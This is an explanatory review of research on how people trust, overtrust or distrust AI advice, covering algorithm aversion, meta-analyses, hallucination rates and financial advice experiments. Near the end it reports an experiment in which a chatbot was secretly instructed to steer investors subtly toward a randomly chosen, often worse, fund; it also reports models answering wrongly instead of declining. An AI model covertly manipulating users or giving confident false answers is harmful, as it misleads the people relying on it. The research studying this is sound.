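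Researchers tested the idea with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82 per cent of them and the average person solved 67 per cent, but how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, although difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected their predictions of a person's results. They also lowered their estimates of ChatGPT more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

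Odd mistakes have a similar effect outside the laboratory. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An understandable error would be to explain where in the car to put the seat, and a stranger one would be to discuss baby food. Among participants who saw the stranger kind of error, 39 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw more understandable errors. Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the people who were put off probably trusted it too little.

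People also seem slow to give up the idea that an AI that is good at one task will be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's skills to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Why a stronger model can do worse in use

A better model can be the worse choice if people generalise wrongly from its answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A second model answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model is at least as good on any set of questions. But after briefly trying both, a user might correctly conclude that the first can only do arithmetic and wrongly conclude that the second can do all three subjects.

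Suppose the user has ten questions in each subject, and that a right answer is worth $10 and a wrong one costs $90, as in the travel example. She asks the first model only the arithmetic questions and gains $100. She asks the second model all 30, gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones, and loses $700. If a wrong answer cost only $5, she would gain $150 from the second model, and it would be the better choice. She would gain the same amount from either model if a wrong answer cost $10.

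Vafa and colleagues prove that for any two imperfect models, one of which can answer everything the other can, some pattern of human choices makes the weaker one do better in use. The proof doesn't show how often people choose that way, so they used their survey to predict what people would believe about eight real models and compared this with what the models got right. They scored each model from zero to one, penalising misplaced belief more heavily the more certain the user needed to be. For a user who needs 50 per cent confidence before relying on an answer, GPT-4 scored best of the eight, at 0.569. For a user who needs 99 per cent, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. They concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

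The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The two scores at the 99 per cent level are only about one point apart, and they are based on predicted beliefs after a single answer. At that level the score is almost entirely an average of how strongly people would disbelieve the answers a model got wrong, so getting fewer wrong does not raise GPT-4's score. A score of about 0.38 means that people would give a wrong answer a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right, whichever model it came from. Someone who insisted on 99 per cent would not rely on an answer she rated at 60. The figures do support the simpler point that people learn little from a single answer about where any of these models will fail.

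### Whether trust carries over between tasks

When a chatbot corrects an essay and then plans a holiday, its user has a reason to treat both jobs as the work of one assistant. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 participants used the same simulated AI for three tasks, in random order. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30 per cent for finding grammatical errors, 60 per cent for planning a day's travel and 90 per cent for answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and participants saw the correct answer after every round.

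People carried some of their trust or distrust in the AI into the next task. For every ten points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. At three points per ten, someone who finished a task believing the AI was right 90 per cent of the time would start the next with an estimate about 18 points higher than someone who finished at 30 per cent.

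Some of this could be general optimism, since a person who gives high ratings on one task may give them on every task. But when the researchers left people's stated beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted what people expected on the next. Because the order of the tasks was random, this suggests that people did carry their impressions over. The paper treats resetting expectations completely between tasks as the rational standard, which is probably too strict. A model that is good at one kind of question may well be somewhat better than average at others, so it would be sensible for a user who knows nothing else about it to carry over a little. How much depends on how strongly real models' abilities correlate across tasks, which an experiment with invented accuracies cannot measure.

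Within each task, participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For example, a user might expect the AI to be right 80 per cent of the time, and hold this view as firmly as if she had seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. She then watches it get three right out of ten. By Bayes' rule, she should count 11 right answers out of 20 and lower her estimate to 55 per cent. If she moves only half as far, she ends at 67.5 per cent, still more than double the true rate of 30 per cent.

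A user who starts out too pessimistic will be just as slow to discover that the AI is good. The experiment showed people the correct answer after each reply, which most chatbots don't do, so users who can't check the replies themselves have even less to learn from.

### Mathematics and factual knowledge in 2026

The gap between what an AI can do and what its successes lead people to expect is now especially wide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. A person with that record would surely be careful about simple facts, or at least admit to not knowing them, so anyone who judges the model by human standards will expect the same of it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar error among professionals, who may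 see strong benchmark results and assume that the gains extend to untested tasks.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 factual questions and scores accuracy separately from what the firm calls the hallucination rate (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate was 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. It later measured 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

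The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 59 per cent and the other 4 per cent. On the remaining 40 questions, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, while the second gives about two wrong answers and declines 38 times. The first model's answers are therefore right about 72 per cent of the time, and the second's about 97 per cent. At the 0.9 threshold of the travel example, a user should rely on the second model but not the first.

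Yet a user who cannot check the answers may well prefer the first model, because it replies to 84 questions and the other to only 62, so it appears more knowledgeable. Experience with one version also goes out of date quickly. Someone who had learned to expect GPT-5.6 Sol to guess nearly every time it lacked the answer would have been too suspicious of its successor.

Benchmarks are not a reliable substitute for trying a model on the work itself. If a set of benchmarks contains nothing like a firm's work, two models with the same average score could differ greatly in how well they do that work, and a manager choosing between them could not tell from the scores.

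### AI presented as a companion or a person

If people misjudge AI partly because they reason about it as they would about a person, presenting it as one might make their judgments worse. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed 470 Americans either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with slightly more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things, giving an average rating of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. But they did not trust the models' output more. Trust was highest after the tool video, at 4.77 out of 7, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31.

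Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Participants agreed with Theta about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen, and they agreed with its wrong answers at least as often as with its right ones. When a reply contradicted itself, agreement fell to 62 per cent overall and to 57 per cent among those who had seen the machine video, which explained how a model predicts the next word. The companion video therefore changed what people thought about the AI's mind but not how much they relied on its factual answers, at least after a few minutes' exposure.

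In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people were more likely to rely too much on an AI when it was presented as human-like. In each of 60 rounds, 117 participants gave a mathematics problem to either a person or an AI and then saw whether the answer was right. People solved 78 per cent of the problems in one set and 23 per cent in the other, while the AI solved 66 per cent in both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the second set. For half the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. For the rest, it was a plain "black box". Participants then made a final choice for 20 more problems, ten from each set. Of those with the human-like AI, 34 per cent used it for everything and 55 per cent chose the best policy, compared with 15 per cent and 73 per cent of those with the black box.

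The human-like version may have encouraged people to think that an AI that was better at one set must be better at both, as a more able person would be. In this case, that mistake would lower the average score only slightly, from 14.4 right answers out of 20 under the best policy to 13.2 if the AI were used for everything. The opposite mistake, giving every problem to a person, would lower it to 10.1.

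## When people prefer an algorithm to a person

Many experiments on trust in AI compare a machine with a person, either by letting people choose between the two or by giving everyone the same advice and varying who is said to have produced it. Two well-known papers, from 2015 and 2019, seem to contradict each other, with the first reporting algorithm aversion and the second algorithm appreciation. Reviews of hundreds of later results find a small average preference for humans. This preference doesn't rule out overtrust, because someone can prefer a human adviser and still think the AI is more accurate than it is.

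### How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 361 people to act as business-school admissions officers. The task was to predict real students' percentile rank among their classmates from facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model, much simpler than today's AI, made predictions from the same facts. One group first saw how accurate the model was for 15 students, another made 15 predictions and saw how accurate their own were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

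The model's predictions were worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's, and when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all the experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

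Seeing the model's mistakes lowered participants' confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the person in only one. A possible reason for the difference is that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, so they may have expected a person to correct an error that the model would repeat. However, Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether this belief caused the choices. Participants also thought the model was more likely than a person to be exactly right, which is evidence against the explanation that people choose humans in the hope of a perfect prediction.

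### Weight on advice

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people advice without showing them how accurate the adviser had been. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were all given 163 pounds as advice, and could then change their guess. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the rest read that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had averaged earlier participants' guesses to get the figure.

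They measured reliance by the weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Weight on advice measures how far a person moves from her first guess toward the advice, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she adopts it completely. If someone first guesses 143 pounds, the advice is 163, and she changes her guess to 152, her weight on advice is 9/20, or 0.45. That was the average when people thought the advice came from an algorithm. If she moves only to 149, it is 6/20, or 0.30, the average when they thought it came from people. The measure doesn't show how accurate she thinks the adviser is, since she may move a long way because she is unsure of her own guess.

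People also gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm when they forecast songs' chart positions (an average weight of 0.37, versus 0.21 for advice labeled as coming from people) and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 versus 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics to predict the result for attraction, and on average they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

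People were less likely to choose the algorithm when the alternative was their own judgement. In a version of the airline task, 88 per cent chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. None of them had seen the algorithm's results, which removes much of the apparent conflict with the earlier paper. In that paper, participants who had not seen the model's results also preferred it or were indifferent, and seeing it make mistakes reduced its appeal. Many chatbot users are closer to the people who saw no results, because they rarely find out which answers were wrong.

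Seventy people who worked in American national security gave less weight to advice than ordinary participants did, whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person. This made them less accurate than ordinary participants on three forecasts of world events and business when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's. But three questions are a small basis for judging experts, and on one of them the advised probability was only 12 per cent for an event that then happened.

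Appreciation doesn't imply overtrust either. In a further experiment, some participants were told that their advice came from an algorithm based on the guesses of 314 people, and others that it came from one of those people, chosen at random. The best weight to give a single stranger's guess is about 0.5, because neither the stranger nor the participant is likely to be more accurate. The best weight for the algorithm's advice is close to 1, because averaging many guesses cancels out much of the error. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the stranger 0.24, so they preferred the algorithm but still relied on it far too little.

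### What the meta-analyses found

Researchers have since pooled hundreds of such results in meta-analyses. They usually report Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average responses divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individual responses vary. Below, a negative *d* means that people respond less favourably to AI than to humans.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades and found an average aversion to AI of *d* = −0.21. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no preference. The aversion was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management. It was weaker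 in more realistic experiments and had almost disappeared in the most recent years. The decline was clearest for judgements of performance and competence, the closest of these measures to a belief about accuracy.

Li, Lai and Wang's *From Tools to Agents* (2025) also found a small and shrinking reluctance to accept AI, using 287 results from more than 119,000 people. The two reviews probably include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

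In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues analysed 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to explain why some experiments find aversion to AI and others find appreciation. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. On average, people preferred AI where both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and humans everywhere else (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

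The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports the four combinations separately. The figures below leave out eight extreme results. The last column shows the range in which the results of about 80 per cent of new studies should fall.

| AI seen as highly capable | Personal treatment seen as important | Average *d* | Expected range for new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
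| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

People unsurprisingly prefer humans for tasks they think humans do better, but the second row shows that they often prefer a human even when they consider the AI highly capable. For instance, a patient may want a doctor who treats her as an individual, even if she doesn't think the doctor makes fewer mistakes than an AI. Researchers therefore cannot use people's preferences to infer how accurate they think an AI is.

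The ranges are wide, so the two conditions explain only part of the variation. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms, and stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. It was stronger too in studies that showed each participant only one of the two sources, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. The finding about robots conflicts with the other large review, in which robots drew the most negative responses. The newest articles Qin and colleagues analysed date from 2022, so their analysis provides little evidence about how people respond to today's chatbots.

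People can also have strong preferences on both sides when the average is near zero. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people in varied settings split about evenly when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

### Financial forecasts and advice

Research on whether people distrust AI about money is especially relevant to fraud, but the experiments have put little of participants' money at risk. In August 2024, researchers asked 1,800 Americans with investment experience what return they expected over the next year from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Participants then read a forecast of 5 per cent and gave a new estimate. The researchers attributed the forecast to analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, to Goldman Sachs analysts using AI, or to an AI model alone.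 The five people with the most accurate estimates would each win €50.

Participants who read the analysts' forecast closed about 52 per cent of the gap between their first estimate and the forecast, compared with about 47 per cent when the analysts had used AI. The difference is small, since someone who first expected 9 per cent would end at about 6.9 per cent in the first case and 7.1 per cent in the second. When the forecast came from the AI model alone, the shortfall relative to the analysts was only half as large and could easily be chance. If distrust of AI were the whole explanation, the AI working alone should have had the least influence, but the analysts who used AI had less.

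Participants' credibility ratings fit that explanation better. On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI's forecast about a quarter of a point less credible than the analysts', and the forecast from analysts using AI fell in between. ChatGPT did no better in a follow-up experiment with 600 other investors. But the AI model was unnamed while the analysts worked for a famous bank, so some of the difference may reflect the bank's reputation. Before reading any forecast, participants had rated AI about as capable as Goldman Sachs's analysts, though slightly less trustworthy.

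Another 600 investors read AI forecasts that differed only in the method the AI was said to use. Those told that it used ordinary least squares, a basic statistical technique, moved further towards its forecast than those told nothing about the method. Naming a deep neural network had no clear effect, although such models generally predict financial returns better. The investors may have trusted a method that sounded simple or familiar, regardless of its accuracy.

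The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) tested whether the source of an investment suggestion affects how closely people follow it. Participants divided a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, fixed-income investments such as bonds, and cash. They received a sound or unsound suggestion from a human, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool.

The Ontario Securities Commission found no discernible difference in how closely people followed investment advice from a human and from an AI. People advised by a human using AI followed the advice most closely, deviating from the suggested allocation 9 per cent less than those advised by a human alone, but this difference could be due to chance. A small difference between the human and the AI might have gone undetected, but the result suggests that any aversion to AI was too weak to stop people taking its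 investment advice. Unsound suggestions from either source also influenced people's allocations.

### Preferring humans while overestimating AI

Neither aversion nor appreciation shows whether people overtrust AI, because both describe how people judge it relative to a human, not relative to its true accuracy. Suppose an investor thinks a human adviser is right 85 per cent of the time and an AI 80 per cent, so she prefers the adviser. She would have the same preference whether the AI is really right 60 per cent of the time, which means she overtrusts it by 20 points, or 95 per cent of the time, which means she underestimates it by 15.

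The admissions experiment shows that people can be averse to an algorithm and still overestimate it. After the paid rounds, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how often the model's predictions and their own had been within five percentiles of the truth. The average bonuses show the actual frequencies.

| What participants had seen | Estimated success of the model | Estimated success of their own predictions |
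|---|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both sets of results | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual success* | *18%* | *14%* |

Every group overestimated the model, including the groups that had become averse to it. Seeing the model's results made people's estimates more accurate, but it also made them less likely to choose the model, even though it was the better forecaster. People who saw both the model's results and their own rated the model higher on average, yet most bet on their own predictions. They also overestimated their own success, so they probably overestimated the model partly because they underestimated how hard the task was.

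The larger airline experiment, with 1,036 participants, produced more mixed results. Participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Even those who had seen some of its results expected about 15. But when asked how far its rankings were from the truth on average, those who had seen no results said 5.1 places, and those who had seen both sets of results said 6.5. The true figure was about 4.3, so both groups underestimated the model on this measure, although a few very high guesses may have raised their averages. The same people can therefore seem to overtrust or underestimate a model, depending on which kind of accuracy researchers ask about.

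These experiments used a simple statistical model that the researchers described to participants as sophisticated. The results show that aversion and overtrust can occur together, but not how often they do with modern AI.

Aversion can also protect people from the consequences of overtrust. The user in the travel example believed that her agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time and expected to gain $5 per booking, but she actually lost $10. If she disliked handing bookings to a machine enough to give up $6 per booking to avoid it, she would make them herself and escape the loss, even though her belief would still be wrong. The same dislike would also stop her from using an agent that really did succeed 95 per cent of the time.

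This protection is weaker when a human alternative is expensive or unavailable. Someone who would choose a human financial adviser over a chatbot at the same price may still use the chatbot because it is free and answers at midnight. If someone is choosing between a trading bot and a savings account, a preference for human advisers has little bearing on the decision. Disliking AI may also fail to protect people from AI-assisted scams, because they may not know that AI is involved. The Ontario Securities Commission's *OSC research finds AI-enhanced scams pose significant risk to investors* reports that participants in one simulation invested 22 per cent more in AI-enhanced scams than in conventional ones.

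But some findings of aversion matter even if people still overestimate AI. The average aversion in the meta-analyses is evidence that people don't generally trust advice more just because it comes from AI. It also suggests that people sometimes underrate algorithms relative to humans. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an earlier review of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms were about 10 per cent more accurate than human forecasters on average. Someone who rated the two equally on those tasks would be underrating the algorithms relative to people, even if she overestimated both.

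Aversion is also fairly easy to reduce. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments and found that attempts to reduce aversion had a small positive effect on average (0.23). Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had a larger effect (0.55). Capogrosso and colleagues consider it promising to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful, though the seller of a bad algorithm can make the same claim.

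## How wrong or self-interested AI advice changes decisions

Preferring human advisers may do little to protect people once they have seen an AI's answer. That answer can be wrong because the AI made a mistake or because whoever runs the AI profits from a bad decision. Experiments published in 2026 tested both cases.

### When the AI makes a mistake

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines how access to an AI's answer affects people's willingness to admit ignorance. The researchers wrote six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, because online text seldom mentions such details and language models learn mostly from text. Step 3.5 Flash, the model that supplied the advice, got nearly all of them wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered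 the questions and could always decline by writing "I don't know" or leaving a blank.

In the first experiment, participants with AI access could put each question to the live model. In the next three, they could ask to see one of the model's recorded answers, and in the fifth, an answer appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that participants declined and the percentage they answered correctly.

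| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Live AI on request | No | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 2. Recorded answers on request | No | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 3. As 2, with confidence ratings | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 4. As 2, with reminders of the payments | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
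| 5. Answers shown automatically | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

People with AI access almost stopped declining to answer questions. When no money was at stake, they also got only 9.2 per cent right across the last three experiments, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without access. The advice therefore replaced some answers that would have been right, as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. Some of those right answers would have been lucky guesses, since the researchers accepted green, brown or blue for the question about the turtle.

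Only the third experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. If the scale is read as a percentage, the average confidence of people with neither the AI nor money at stake was close to their accuracy, at about 30 per cent confident and 28 per cent correct. People with the AI but no money at stake were 76 per cent confident and 10 per cent correct.

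Payments made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, which reminded participants of the payments before every question, those with AI access asked for its answer on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3 without payments. They also declined more questions and got more right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payments on declining, but found no sign of this. The improvement suggests that people can disregard an AI's answer when they have a reason to, although the experiments did not record whether they looked answers up elsewhere. Judging from the figures, people with the AI still lost about 36 cents on the six questions, while people without it lost 3 cents.

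Under these payments, a person should answer only if she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who answers when 74 per cent confident is following that rule, so her mistake is in her belief about the answer. But many people did not follow the rule. Participants without the AI answered about four questions in five, although their average confidence was only 38 per cent. Whether people decline to answer is therefore an imperfect measure of what they believe.

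An experiment in which the AI's advice is almost always wrong also cannot show whether people follow AI too often in general. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, but the participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 ordinary film questions right and a user alone would get 28. She would score 80 by copying every answer and never saying "I don't know", though much the same behaviour cost the participants money.

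The design also can't measure how well people tell right advice from wrong, because the AI gave almost no right answers. The researchers leave open whether people would decline as rarely if the AI were usually right. Other models would have given better advice. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, all three failed the hardest one, about a character's car, but often got the others right.

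### Doubting, checking and relying

Many people get AI advice on the website of a company, hospital or employer, and the organization's name may make the answer seem official. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to false answers from such systems. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it against another source and relying on it in a decision. A person who checks an answer may still miss the error.

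These distinctions affect what an organisation should fix. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 100 passengers the wrong refund rule and 70 of them rely on it. If none of the 70 doubted the answer, the airline needs to make passengers more suspicious. If most of them doubted it but could not find the real rule, a link to the policy would help more. A researcher who counted only how many passengers relied on the answer could not tell these cases apart.

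Researchers know much more about who relies on false answers than about who notices or checks them. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined checking, two examined doubt, and none examined all three. Most used quizzes, searches or simulated advice. Blanchard and colleagues found that studies of organisations' own advisers in real settings are rare, so it is unclear whether a familiar logo makes people less careful.

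Some of the reviewed experiments show that doubting an AI's answer does not always stop people from accepting it. In one, by Liu and colleagues, 77 people did a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip using a language model, and the researchers had inserted plausible falsehoods into its answers. The people who relied on the model too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task, and they sometimes accepted a falsehood after hesitating over it. In another experiment, people shopping for a car were more satisfied with a language-model search tool than with a conventional search engine, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. An organisation that measures only user satisfaction could miss this problem.

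People can also make poor decisions with an AI that can find the right answer on its own. The review describes an experiment in which 1,298 people tried to identify medical conditions from written cases. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people using their usual sources. The information was lost somewhere in the conversation, so researchers who recorded only the final decision could mistake this for distrust of the AI.

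The organisation's name can also affect who pays for an error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Customers who expect a company to compensate them for its own chatbot's errors may therefore be right, whereas the investors in the FCA's survey who expected compensation for bad advice from general-purpose chatbots were wrong. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects in the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed.

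### A chatbot that promotes one of two funds

Investors already use AI for advice that someone may have an interest in influencing. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, cite a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 54 per cent had used AI to get information about investments. Their own experiment used a working chatbot, unlike frauds with no real AI behind them, and a choice between two usable products, one of which was always better.

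Each investor first decided how much of a 100-unit income to invest in each of six periods. She then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9 per cent of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and 3 per cent. If she invested *x* units in each period, her fund would finally be worth

(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index.

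The growth term is the same for both funds, so market performance doesn't affect which is better. For an investor who puts in 50 units, the first two terms come to 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 with fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 with fund B. For an investor who puts in 100, they come to 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B. Fund A is better up to 66 units and fund B from 67, so every investor had one right answer, whatever her attitude to risk.

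The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. For each investor, the researchers picked a fund at random and instructed the chatbot to steer the investor subtly towards it without revealing the instruction. They didn't tell it which arguments to use. When they asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it chose correctly 99 per cent of the time, so it rarely promoted the worse fund by mistake.

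Greubel and colleagues also tested a chatbot presented as belonging to the investor's bank, and human advisers who earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Adviser promotes the worse fund | Adviser promotes the better fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 34.4 | 87.2 |
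| Bank's chatbot | 35.2 | 90.0 |
| Ordinary people | 48.8 | 80.1 |
| Professional financial advisers | 38.4 | 82.2 |

Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund. The neutrally presented chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. At those rates, such a chatbot would improve on no advice only if it promoted the better fund in more than about 55 per cent of its conversations. If it chose which fund to promote at random, about 61 per cent of investors would choose the better fund, slightly fewer than with no advice.

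Investors who chose well unaided were also easy to mislead. Among those for whom fund B was better, 87.7 per cent chose it without advice, but only 48.4 per cent did when the neutral chatbot promoted fund A. The researchers therefore doubt that financial literacy is enough to protect people. But the evidence for this is unclear, because many of these investors may simply have picked the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for them. That would help explain why only 28.1 per cent of investors for whom fund A was better chose well unaided, which is well below chance. The chatbot may have led people to abandon a rule of thumb more than a real understanding of the fees.

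Choosing the wrong fund also cost little. At the index's average growth rate, an investor who invested everything lost about 6 pence, and nobody stood to lose more than about 9 pence on average. People might be more careful with a pension, but small differences in annual fees compound over decades, and real products are harder to compare than these two.

The investors were only slightly less satisfied when the neutral chatbot gave bad advice, rating their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could prompt a firm to audit its chatbot, but a gap this small would be hard to spot without many ratings or a good chatbot for comparison.

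### Human advisers with the same incentive

The bank's chatbot had more influence than the ordinary people who acted as advisers. It raised the share of good choices by 9.9 percentage points more than they did when promoting the better fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. This could be partly because some of the human advisers did not know which fund was better, whereas the chatbot could nearly always identify it.

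Professional advisers came closer to matching the chatbot. The two chatbot versions combined were 6.4 points more effective than the professionals at promoting the better fund and 3.6 points more effective at promoting the worse one. The evidence for the first difference is weak and the second could easily be chance, partly because only 200 investors met a professional. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a chatbot can steer investors better than an untrained person can, but much weaker evidence that it can do so better than a professional.

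Greubel and colleagues compared the transcripts to look for the cause. Investors exchanged about as many messages with people as with chatbots, and both kinds of adviser talked mostly about fees. The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was from 1 to 9, without telling it who had written the advice. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the gap in success from 12.2 points to 2.2, though a gap of 6.3 points remained when the analysis also adjusted for differences in style. GPT-5 mini had written the chatbots' advice, so its ratings may have favoured its own way of arguing. Ratings from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results, which makes such a bias less likely to be the whole explanation.

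### Disclosing the adviser's interest

Telling investors that the adviser had something to gain did not noticeably reduce the chatbot's influence. In the bank version of the experiment, the researchers told investors that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. Whether the chatbot promoted the better or the worse fund made a difference of 54.8 percentage points in investors' choices, compared with 52.8 in the neutral version.

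But the disclosure did not tell investors how large the bonus was or which fund would earn it, so they could not tell which way the advice might be biased. An investor who took the warning seriously could only have ignored the chatbot. A specific disclosure, such as "The bank earns more if you choose fund A", would have been more useful, but the experiment did not test one. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from the disclosure that was tested. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that disclosure could have prevented bad choices by up to about nine investors in 100.

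A more explicit disclosure might not work either. Greubel and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Salvi and colleagues, in which chatbots persuaded people to choose sponsored products. Explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. People may not connect a general disclosure about payment with the specific argument they are reading, especially if the argument sounds reasonable.

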